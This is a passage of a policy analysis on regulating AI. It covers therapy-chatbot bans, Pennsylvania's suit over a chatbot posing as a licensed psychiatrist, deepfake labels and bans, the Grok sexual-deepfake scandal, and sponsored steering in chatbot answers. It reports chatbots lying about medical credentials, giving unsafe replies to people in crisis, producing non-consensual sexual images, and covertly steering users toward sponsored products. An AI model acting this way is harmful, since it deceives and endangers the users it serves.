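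Whether users are better off depends on c, the share of use the ban stopped, and k, how harmful the substitute is compared with the app it replaced. The reports of Ash's withdrawal don't include how many people lost access or what they did next. A survey could have estimated c by asking people in Illinois and in a state without a ban, before and after August 2025, whether they had recently talked to any chatbot about their mental health. It's too late to start one in Illinois, but the next state to pass a ban could still do so in time. App downloads by state and usage logs from the large AI companies would also help.

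The result would depend heavily on which products the survey counts. Suppose 100,000 people in a state talk to chatbots about their mental health, 95,000 of them on general assistants and 5,000 on specialized apps. A ban closes the apps, and 3,000 of their users move to a general assistant while 2,000 stop. The share who stop, c, is 40% of the specialized apps' users but only 2% of all 100,000 people. Because 60% of the apps' former users now use a general assistant, total harm to the 5,000 rises if the assistant is more than about 1.67 times as harmful as the app it replaced.

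Ash's message is based on the assumption that k is above 1, but k could easily be lower. A general assistant from a leading developer may handle a suicidal message better than a small company's app. Researchers could test this by sending the same crisis messages to both and having clinicians grade the replies without knowing which chatbot wrote them. A trial that randomly assigned people to one or the other and followed their symptoms for several months would be better. Lawsuits against ChatGPT don't show whether k is above 1, because a product with far more users would attract more lawsuits even if it were safer.

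### What therapy chatbots have done well and badly

The best evidence of what people might lose under a ban comes from Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth trained on example conversations they had written. In March 2025 they published the first known randomized trial of generative AI as a mental health treatment. It included 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 of them used Therabot, while the other 104 were on a waiting list.

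Eight weeks after the start, depression scores had fallen by an average of 7.9 points among Therabot users with depression and 4.2 points among those on the waiting list. The differences between the groups were medium to large across the three conditions (d of roughly 0.6 to 0.9). Participants rated their relationship with Therabot about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist.

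Depression also improved in people on the waiting list, who got nothing, by more than half as much as in people who used Therabot. A comparison with a waiting list also can't show whether Therabot is better than a self-help book or a sympathetic friend. Staff monitored every conversation and intervened when a reply was harmful or departed from the evidence, which would be hard to do for a cheap app with many users. Nicholas Jacobson, the clinical psychologist whose lab ran the trial, told Newsday that larger studies are needed and that the field should be far more cautious.

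The trial is therefore weak evidence for the apps that Illinois and Nevada have banned. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association thinks a chatbot that experts helped design and humans monitor could help people before they reach a crisis, but told Newsday, "That's not what's on the commercial market currently." The bans will probably do more harm in the future than they do now. Jacobson pointed out that Illinois gave developers no clear way to show that an app was safe and effective.

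A 2026 bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have exempted clinical research at academic medical centers. Researchers would have had to get approval from an ethics board, provide real-time monitoring for crises, and use a chatbot only alongside licensed care. The House sent the bill back to its Rules Committee on March 27, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 5003* (2026).

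ATA Action (2026), a telemedicine trade group, supported the bill but wanted it to exempt software that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared. Otherwise, it argued, patients could use a program during its development and then lose it once it met the higher standard of clearance. That objection is hard to answer. An exemption for cleared products would turn the ban into a licensing rule and give companies a reason to run trials. Few apps would benefit soon, because companies sell most of them as "wellness" products, which Gerke notes the FDA doesn't review.

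The case for a ban rests on what chatbots have told people in danger. Gerke cites a chatbot that advised a fictional recovering addict to take a small amount of methamphetamine to cope. It was a research model trained to win users' approval, so its reply shows what such training can do but not how often a commercial app would fail this way. In a 2025 study, Jared Moore and colleagues posed as a user who had just lost their job and asked which bridges in New York City were taller than 25 meters. A therapy chatbot expressed sympathy and gave the height of the Brooklyn Bridge's towers.

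General models also failed some of the team's tests, including by encouraging delusions. Developers have replaced those models several times since, so the current failure rate is probably lower. But neither kind of law does much to help the person asking about bridges. Utah's required notice would not change the chatbot's reply, and an Illinois resident can ask a general assistant the same question. A rule requiring every widely used chatbot to pass a test of how it responds to crisis messages would address the danger more directly.

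### Whether the bans protect patients or jobs

Illinois officials openly gave protecting jobs as a reason for the ban. They described the law as protecting patients "while also protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers," as quoted in National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025). The act's purpose section mentions only consumers. Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, sees a mix of real safety concerns and economic protectionism. Kyle Hillman lobbied for both bans through the National Association of Social Workers, which represents people whose work the bans protect.

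Mario Treto, who heads the Illinois agency that enforces the ban, defended it to Newsday by saying that therapy takes empathy, clinical judgment and ethical responsibility, and that AI can't truly replicate any of these yet. Gerke adds that nobody vets these chatbots the way a state vets therapists, and that the chatbots tend to agree with users to keep them engaged, which can reinforce harmful thinking.

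The disagreement is sharpest over people who can't get a therapist. Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* warns that a premature ban could deny residents a safe and effective treatment. Wright likewise points to a national shortage of providers and high costs. Hillman thinks it shows privilege to tell people with serious problems that there aren't enough therapists, "but here's a bot." That is a good argument for funding more therapists but a weaker one for a ban, because banning the chatbot doesn't provide a therapist, and many of these people will end up with a general assistant or nothing.

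A profession's interest in a rule doesn't make the rule wrong, since licensing human therapists also protects patients and incomes. But Illinois bars even licensed therapists from letting a chatbot talk with clients under supervision. Fear of unqualified providers doesn't explain that very well, because a therapist who used one would be qualified and could lose their license over the result. The best safety argument is that no therapist could check every reply in time. The law could have required the kind of monitoring the Therabot team did and let therapists decide whether it was worth the effort.

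Illinois's ban may also face a free-speech challenge. In 2025 Rinehart suggested that the Supreme Court's case on Colorado's counseling law might show how to bring one. The counselor who challenged that law has since won, but the Court objected to the law because it discriminated by viewpoint, and Illinois forbids AI therapy whatever views the chatbot expresses.

### Pennsylvania's suit over a chatbot psychiatrist

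Pennsylvania had no law on therapy chatbots when it sued Character.AI on May 1, 2026. It relied on its decades-old Medical Practice Act, which forbids practicing medicine without a license. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie. The character's description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

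The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor." It then claimed a degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and a Pennsylvania license, and gave an invalid license number.

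A notice that Emilie was an AI would not have corrected the lie about the license, and the investigator already knew he was on a chatbot site. Nevada's ban on AI systems that claim to be doctors fits the conduct better, but it applies only if the company makes the claim itself or knowingly causes or programs the system to make it. Character.AI could argue that its users write the characters. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act doesn't require the state to show that anyone was injured, but the state does have to persuade a court that a company practices medicine when a character on its site pretends to be a doctor. Governor Shapiro's administration wants an injunction to stop the company's bots from posing as licensed professionals and giving medical advice.

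Character.AI had until September 1 to respond, according to Lopopolo. Its maker filed for bankruptcy in October with a $20 million offer from Disney for its assets (Law360's *Meet The Attorneys Guiding Character.AI Through Ch. 11*). Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, but federal law lets states continue cases that enforce their regulatory powers, so the suit may continue. Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general asked for protections in any sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that the company holds private conversations about users' mental health, including some with characters that posed as therapists.

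Suing one company leaves its rivals in business. A month after Pennsylvania sued, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reported that chatbots on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI had also supplied false Pennsylvania medical license numbers. The reporter had asked for the numbers and in some cases had created the doctor character, so this shows how easily the chatbots can be prompted to give false numbers, but not how often they do.

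Licensing laws might also apply to general assistants. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on mental health treatment. If that argument succeeds, an old rule about who may practice medicine will cover ChatGPT, which Ash's former users in Illinois can still use.

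## Labels and bans for deepfakes

A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered video, image or audio that appears to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. Whether a label can help depends on whether the deepfake mainly harms viewers or the person it shows. A fake confession by a politician does harm mainly by misleading viewers, so a label that corrects them could remove much of the harm. But a fake nude picture of a schoolgirl humiliates her even if everyone at her school knows that software made it.

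### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act splits the duty to disclose between the company that builds a generator and whoever publishes its output. Under Article 50(2), providers must mark AI-generated output in a machine-readable format, which viewers don't see unless a platform reads the mark and shows a label. Under Article 50(4), deployers (people or organizations that use an AI system) must disclose that a deepfake is artificial. Artists and satirists may do this in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

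Both duties began on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the act, gave providers of generators already on the market four more months to add the marks. Since December 2, a provider that omits the marks has risked a fine, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The maximum fine is the same as for failing to disclose a chatbot.

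The people most likely to publish malicious deepfakes are the hardest to reach with a labeling rule. The AI Act doesn't count someone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes as a deployer, so a private troll has no duty to label anything. A propagandist can download an open model and remove the code that marks its output as AI-generated. Most of the content labeled under Article 50 will probably come from people who never meant to deceive anyone.

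### Viewers who know that a video is fake

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, that tested whether people still rely on a video after reading that it is fake. The first two used a one-minute clip, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, in which a fictional local official admits to taking a bribe. The third used a video in which a fictional vegan influencer confesses to eating meat.

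Before watching the video, some participants read a specific warning that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the second experiment, others read only a general warning that deepfakes exist. Control groups watched a version with slot machine noise drowning out the incriminating words. The table shows the share of each group who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

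| Experiment | Control | Fake, no warning | Fake, general warning | Fake, specific warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (bribe) | 12.0% | Not tested | Not tested | 53.3% |
| 2 (bribe) | 10.4% | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| 3 (eating meat) | Not tested | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |

Across the three experiments, 84 of the 159 people who read the specific warning (53%) still relied on the fake to find the person guilty, though in the second experiment slightly under half did. Some didn't believe the warning, which explains only part of the result. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people warned said afterward that they thought the video was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 relied on it anyway.

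In the second experiment, the warning still cut the share of people who relied on the fake from 86.5% to 47.1%, compared with 10.4% in the control group. It therefore removed about half of the video's influence, a harm cut (r) of about 0.5. That is far more than any banner achieved against a flattering chatbot.

Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the task itself may have caused some of the video's remaining influence. John Carter doesn't exist, and participants knew little about him beyond what the video showed, so some may have treated his confession as part of a story, much as filmgoers accept that a character committed the crime they saw on screen. Participants' written explanations gave no sign of this confusion, but the experiments can't rule it out.

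*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two later experiments, each with 1,250 British adults. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run crash, and most then watched a deepfake witness name a politician as the driver. A specific warning lowered viewers' ratings of the politician's guilt, but those ratings were still higher than the ratings from people who had seen no video. They were still higher when a voiceover also described the witness as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Together, the warning and this voiceover cut the deepfake's effect by about half, compared with an unwarned group that heard the witness described as a respected doctor.

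*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which Michael Hameleers and colleagues showed genuine or fake speeches by real politicians to more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults. One fake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathizing with the people who stormed the US Capitol. Viewers found the fakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, yet they thought less of the politicians afterward, and the politicians' own supporters turned against them most. Fact-checks lowered belief in the videos further but didn't repair the reputations. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week, but a fake released two days before a vote could still hurt a candidate.

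A mistaken warning can also do harm. When Clark and Lewandowsky put the specific warning on a genuine video of the bribe confession, the share of people who found Carter guilty because of the video fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. A corrupt official could get the same benefit by calling a real recording a deepfake. The general warning also lowered belief in Carter's guilt when the video was real, and it didn't make people more likely to recognize the fake. Clark and Lewandowsky sensibly advise against general warnings.

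### Labels on images and on arguments

Smaller, more realistic labels have smaller effects. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (*Labeling AI-generated media online*, 2025) showed each of 7,579 Americans one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image that had circulated online. One image showed Donald Trump confronting police officers during an arrest that never happened that way. Some posts had a small banner under the image, and its wording varied.

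On average, labels lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.21 standard deviations in the first of two experiments and 0.25 in the second. They lowered stated willingness to share the post by only 0.15 and 0.11. A banner that just described the image as AI-generated had no significant effect on sharing in either experiment. The most effective wording, which added that the image could mislead people, reduced belief by 0.34. A label that warns of deception therefore seems to work better than one that only explains how the image was made, but Article 50(4) requires only the explanation.

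The banners may have had less effect than Clark and Lewandowsky's warnings because they were easier to miss. Some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants said they hadn't noticed the label at first. Spearing and colleagues showed their warning on its own for at least five seconds. A platform could copy that design by covering a known deepfake with a screen viewers have to click through.

An AI label had no detectable effect on how persuasive written arguments were. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message on one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about its author. They rated their support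 for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a margin of error of nearly 2 points. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, so disbelief can't explain why the difference was so small. The labels also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they meant to share it.

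These results are consistent because the two kinds of content persuade for different reasons. A video of a confession is evidence only if the confession happened, so viewers who learn that it is fake have good reason to discount it, and they do, though not completely. The strength of an argument for paying student athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in their messages, so readers who learned that an AI model wrote them had no particular reason to change their minds.

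The null result is therefore weaker evidence against labels than it first appears. Calling the model an "expert" may also have canceled out some distrust, and a blunter label could have more effect. But it still wouldn't identify a false statistic in a well-written argument. Someone would have to check the claim, just as they would if a human had written it. AI labels on persuasive text probably do little good, and they would take attention away from labels on faked recordings.

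### Fakes that carry no label

Labels have worked in experiments where the researchers knew which content was fake and labeled all of it. But when Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, uploaded 516 AI-generated posts to major platforms including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube in 2025, the platforms correctly labeled only about 30% of them. The test came before the EU's marking duty began, so the share may have risen since, at least for images from large companies' generators.

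The share of deepfakes' influence that labels remove falls in proportion to the share of fakes that go unlabeled. If a prominent warning removes half of a fake's influence and platforms label 30% of fakes, labels remove only 15% of the total influence. An ordinary small banner would remove less.

Labeling some fakes may also make the others look real. Wittenberg and colleagues call this risk "implied authenticity". Viewers who are used to labels may assume that someone has checked the unlabeled pictures. Given the figures above, labels would do no good overall if they made unlabeled fakes 21% more influential. Nobody has measured the effect for deepfakes on a real platform. Spearing and colleagues cite studies with conflicting results, since warnings about AI content sometimes make people distrust everything, including true reports.

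Machine-readable marks should help platforms identify fakes if the platforms check for them. The marks could also let a newspaper prove where a genuine photograph came from. That may turn out to be more useful, because photographers have a strong incentive to keep marks that forgers would remove.

### Why election bans fared badly in American courts

Some American states tried to ban election deepfakes instead. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign ad that used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice to mock her. Elon Musk shared it, and Governor Newsom of California said such manipulation should be illegal. In September Newsom signed Assembly Bill 2839, which barred people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive content about candidates in the 120 days before an election. A companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove some election deepfakes and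 label others. Kohls sued immediately, and companies including X later joined the legal challenge.

In *Kohls v. Bonta*, federal judge John Mendez blocked most of California's AB 2839 in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. Because the law restricted political speech based on its content, it had to pass strict scrutiny. It failed partly because it reached far beyond fraud and could cover any deceptive video likely to hurt a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. There was also a less restrictive remedy, since candidates and fact-checkers could reply to the videos.

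The court rejected AB 2839's label requirement as well as its ban. The law allowed parody if it carried a disclaimer in letters as large as the largest other text in the video. On Kohls's video, that disclaimer would have filled the screen and left no room for the parody. The lenient test for required factual statements in commerce doesn't apply to labels that a state requires on political satire.

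Mendez struck down AB 2655 in the same month for a different reason. Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from most liability for what their users post, and he found that it overrode California's rule. More careful drafting could narrow the definition of a deepfake, but it could not exempt a state law from Section 230.

Minnesota's ban is harsher because it makes sharing some election deepfakes a crime, with up to five years in prison for a repeat offense. Kohls and a state legislator challenged it first. A federal judge refused to block the law in January 2025, and an appeals court agreed, because Kohls's videos were labeled parodies that the law probably didn't cover and the legislator had waited too long to sue. Those rulings left the law in force without deciding whether it was constitutional. X Corp. sued in April 2025, arguing that the threat of prosecution would push platforms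 to delete lawful political speech and that Section 230 overrides the law.

Losing these bans probably harms voters less than the bans' supporters fear. Candidates have a strong incentive to expose a fake and an audience to tell, prominent warnings remove perhaps half of the fake's influence, and the rest may fade within days. A ban requires an official or a platform to decide, in the middle of a campaign, which attacks on a politician are too deceptive to allow. The difficult case is a plausible fake released the night before a vote, when there is no time for a reply or a court order.

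States have more room to forbid lies about when, where and how to vote. The US Supreme Court indicated in 2018 that states may ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting procedures. Such a ban would cover an AI-generated robocall that gives the wrong election date, and enforcing it would not require anyone to judge whether a joke about a candidate went too far.

### Sexual deepfakes and the person shown

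A sexual deepfake harms the person shown even if a label tells viewers it is fake, because she loses control over the image of her own body. Classmates or colleagues may share the picture because they know it is fake and find it funny. The label therefore does almost nothing to change how viewers respond. Replying publicly, as a political candidate usually would to a deepfake, would draw more people to the picture.

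The Grok scandal showed that knowing an image is AI-generated does little to reduce the harm of sexualized deepfakes. In late December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok gained the ability to edit pictures on X, and an "avalanche" of sexualized deepfakes of women and girls followed, as Seck and Maier (2026) wrote in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*. Users replied to a woman's photograph by asking Grok to undress her, and Grok often posted the result publicly under its own name, so viewers knew where the picture came from without a label.

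Counts of the images vary widely. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) refers to thousands of nude images, while Euronews (2026) reports millions of non-consensual sexually explicit ones. Different definitions may explain much of the gap, because many users asked for bikinis or underwear instead of full nudity.

X announced restrictions after an international outcry, but the restrictions didn't apply to people who used Grok's built-in assistant, according to a Politico report cited in BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal*. A user who couldn't get a picture from one of the company's products could try another.

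### Takedowns in the United States

The United States already had a federal law on sexual deepfakes when the scandal broke. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025 after it passed the House by 409 votes to 2. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, subject to conditions such as intended or actual harm when the person is an adult. The maximum prison sentence is two years for images of adults and three for images of children. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements for platforms.

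The act bans publishing the images but leaves the software that makes them legal. Its definition covers an AI image only if a reasonable person couldn't tell it from an authentic one. A defendant might argue that a large "AI-generated" label takes a picture outside the definition. If a court agreed, labeling would protect the publisher without helping the victim.

A 2024 experiment at the University of Michigan supports setting a legal deadline for removal. Li Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X and reported half as copyright violations and half as non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours and none of the others within three weeks. Platforms risked liability under copyright law if they ignored a notice, while X's nudity policy was voluntary. The sample was small and limited to one platform, but the difference between the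 groups was large.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the 48-hour removal deadline gives platforms little time to check a complaint and that the act has few safeguards against false ones. A politician could try to remove an embarrassing picture that isn't intimate. For victims, the bigger problem is that they must find the image first, and by then people may have saved it or passed it on in private messages.

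The act's criminal provisions should do better in court than the election bans. The highest courts of several states, including Minnesota, have upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent. Those courts relied heavily on privacy, which applies less clearly when the body in the picture isn't the victim's. But sexual deepfakes contribute little to public debate, and replying with more speech can't repair the harm, so the two strongest arguments against California's election law are much weaker here.

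### The EU ban on nudification

The EU also banned nudification software, which turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, members approved the ban by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as part of a package that also delayed other duties under the AI Act. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, the day the grace period for machine-readable marks ended. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than double the maximum for missing marks.

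Under the ban, providers may not sell or offer an AI system intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. A provider selling a system for making such images of consenting adults must build in a way to collect and prove consent. A general image generator or chatbot may stay on the market if it has adequate safeguards. The Parliament and Council list examples such as removing sexual material from training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and responding to reports of misuse.

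A general system violates the ban only if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the forbidden images and lacks reasonable safeguards. The law sets a demanding standard for these safeguards, which should match the state of the art and withstand foreseeable workarounds that don't require significant technical changes. OpenAI and Google already block requests for sexual images of people, but users can get around the blocks (Köver, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, 2026). When the ban took effect, the Commission was still collecting comments on its draft guidelines and planned to continue until January 8, 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026).

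The ban for adults covers only images that show genitals, bare buttocks, female breasts or explicit sexual activity. It expressly excludes realistic pictures of partly dressed people whose intimate parts are covered. Much of what users asked Grok for, such as a stranger in a bikini, appears to remain legal under this provision, though privacy or harassment laws may apply. The exclusion protects swimwear retailers and their virtual fitting rooms, but it leaves little protection for a girl whose classmates circulate a fake picture of her in underwear.

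The new ban mainly targets businesses that sell apps for making such images. It also applies to deployers who use AI to make them, but the AI Act excludes purely personal use, so criminal law will usually govern cases such as a teenager using an app to make a fake nude of a classmate. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalize sharing such deepfakes by June 2027.

### Whether bans reduce the supply or move it

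A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too soon to judge the ban, but the result shows that few of these businesses shut down voluntarily. Many are obscure companies with no office in Europe and little fear of a fine.

Enforcement varies by country. Köver reports that Germany's network regulator received more than 40 new staff positions for its work on the AI Act. The Brussels Times reported that 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban. The European Commission can supervise an AI system embedded in a very large platform, so it wouldn't have to wait for a national authority in a case like Grok on X.

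Earlier crackdowns reduced access to some services but moved part of the supply elsewhere. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification sites, which together had received more than 200 million visits in six months. By mid-2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or blocked users in California. The city attorney's figures don't show whether those sites' customers stopped using nudification services or switched to one of the remaining sites.

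In May 2025 Civitai, a site where people share image models, banned models designed to imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. By July the news site 404 Media had found that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to another site, Hugging Face. Anyone who has already downloaded such a model can keep using it on their own computer, where no filter or takedown request applies. Under the EU rules, Köver explains, someone who removes an open model's safeguards becomes responsible for the modified version, which is fair to the original developer but hard to enforce against an anonymous user.

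Substitution weakens the case for this ban less than it does for a ban on companion or therapy chatbots. A fake nude harms the person shown about equally whichever program made it, so the substitute harm (k) should be close to 1. A ban with a reach (c) of only 30% would therefore prevent about 30% of the harm, while a label would prevent almost none. The ban also blocks little of value, because it allows images made with consent.

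The maximum value of c depends mostly on casual users. Köver describes sites that need only an email address and provide the first few pictures free. Euronews reports more than 705 million downloads of deepfake pornography apps worldwide, though downloads don't measure how many people made such images. A fourteen-year-old who found an app through an advertisement is much less likely to install and learn to run an open model than a man who has made these pictures for years.

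That makes large intermediaries a better target than the sites themselves. A 2025 Indicator analysis of 85 nudification sites found that 62 used hosting or content delivery from Amazon or Cloudflare and 54 had used Google's sign-in system. On the day the EU ban took effect, the Commission demanded that Apple, Google and Meta explain how they keep such apps off their platforms (Benton, 2026, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*). A site that can't advertise, appear in an app store or take card payments can stay online and still lose most of its customers. Regulators should therefore track visits and payments from the EU, because counting the sites that still load would miss that decline.

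## Labels, archives and targeting bans in advertising

Advertising law uses three tools that affect different people. A label informs viewers about the ad they are seeing. An archive is a public database where journalists, researchers and regulators can compare thousands of ads that no single viewer would see. A targeting ban forbids advertisers from choosing an audience in certain ways, such as by religion, but leaves the ad legal. The European Union uses all three, and in 2025 a law combining them led Google and Meta to stop selling political ads there.

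### AI disclaimers on political ads

By October 2024, about two dozen American states required labels on political ads that use AI, according to Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). That year, Scott Brennen and colleagues at New York University tested disclaimers from state laws on more than 1,000 people, using ads in which the candidates and county races were invented. The disclaimers hurt the candidate who ran an attack ad more than the candidate under attack, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*. Viewers rated the target as more trustworthy and appealing than the attacker.

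This "backfire effect", as Brennen's team called it, is a good result when the ad is deceptive, because it hurts the campaign that made the ad and gives other campaigns a reason not to make similar ones. But it may also hurt a candidate who used AI only to generate a picture of a park.

A study by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants suggests that disclaimers don't help viewers tell these cases apart. The researchers put AI disclaimers on a mix of real and fake videos, and viewers became more distrustful of the message even when the video contained no AI content, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. Consultants make these ads and may want fewer disclaimers, but the result fits the earlier finding that people have less trust in those who admit using AI. Gallegos and colleagues, however, found that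 an AI label didn't make written arguments less persuasive. Labels may affect how people see the speaker more than how they judge an argument.

If a disclaimer loses votes, a campaign can stop using AI or leave the disclaimer off. Few consultants defend leaving it off. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports that 20% of Republican consultants, 11% of Democratic ones and 6% of nonpartisan ones said it was ethical to make an ad entirely with AI and not disclose it. Consultants may act differently in a close race than their survey answers suggest.

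*Demystifying Generative AI Disclosures*, by the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that the disclaimers help viewers check a claim by telling them where it came from. In Brennen's study, participants from both parties also wanted a disclaimer whenever an ad used AI, even harmlessly. But a rule limited to ads that show events that never happened would probably work better, because the loss of trust would then fall mostly on campaigns that risk misleading people.

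### New York's synthetic performers

New York has required a similar disclosure in commercial ads since June 9, 2026. A business that creates an ad must conspicuously disclose any "synthetic performer" in it, meaning a digitally created figure that looks like a real human performer but not like any identifiable person. This duty applies even if nothing in the ad is misleading, according to Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026). The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, according to News12 New York (2026). The penalty applies only if the business actually knows that the performer is synthetic.

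It is unclear how a shopper should use a label saying that a model is AI-generated. A coat may hang differently on a generated model than on a person, but the label doesn't show whether the picture is accurate. A retailer can also mislead shoppers about the fit by pinning the coat on a human model.

Governor Kathy Hochul said the law both protects consumers and "respects our creative workforce". The second aim depends on how brands respond. If customers dislike the label, some brands will hire actors to avoid it. This could happen, since Kickstarter projects that used AI appeared to lose backers after a disclosure rule, but nobody appears to have measured it in New York. A large brand could also treat New York's fines as a business cost, as with California's fines for undisclosed chatbots.

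### Ads inside chatbot answers

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, for adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. OpenAI (2026) promised that ads would not influence the chatbot's answers. The ads appear in a separate box, which was labeled "Sponsored" until June and is now labeled "Ad" (Search Engine Roundtable, *ChatGPT Ads Drops Sponsored Label For Ad Label*, 2026).

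Two preregistered experiments from January and February 2026 suggest that keeping the ad out of the answer matters far more than how the label is worded. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalog, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". Afterward, participants said whether they had noticed any steering and which books they thought the system had promoted. The last column shows, on average, what share of the books a participant named were sponsored. Participants who noticed no steering count as zero.

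| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

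Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time, so the persuasive chatbot added about 41 percentage points. The warning and labels together removed 5.7 points, or 14% of the effect. The margin of error is about 7 points, so the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to about twice as large. A chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally added about 7 points. By that measure, banning sponsors from influencing what the chatbot says would remove about 83% of the effect while still letting the company sell the top position.

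The labels may have failed because much of the chatbots' persuasion came from making the alternatives less appealing. They attached caveats to unsponsored books or described them flatly, and both practices predicted a sponsored choice better than praise for the sponsored book did. Users can't tell from a "Sponsored" tag on one book that the lukewarm description of another is part of the sales pitch.

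The harm in this case was slight. The sponsored books were no worse than the others, and participants in all groups were about equally willing to keep their chosen book rather than take a $1 bonus. When the researchers told participants about the steering, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion, including the group that had seen labels all along. The same technique could do serious harm if the chatbot were recommending loans or medicines.

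In an older experiment, reported in *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked product placements into its answers and tested it on 179 people. Even with a disclosure on the screen, 49% noticed no ads, and very few clicked on the notice. Participants found answers with unlabeled ads more credible and helpful than answers with no ads, while the disclosure made the chatbot seem less trustworthy. As with sales chatbots, a company that discloses may be at a competitive disadvantage to one that doesn't.

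Users have one good defense. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models whose operators had nudged them toward sponsored products. A short request from the user cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models and to zero in two OpenAI models. But users have to suspect steering before they make the request, and most of the book buyers never suspected it.

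A good rule would turn OpenAI's promise into a legal duty. Outsiders can't easily check the promise from the answers alone, because a recommendation for a sponsored hotel may also be honest advice, so a regulator would need access to the instructions the company gives the model. Utah already has a narrow rule of this type, which bars mental health chatbots from using what a user typed to choose an ad.

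### What ad archives contain and leave out

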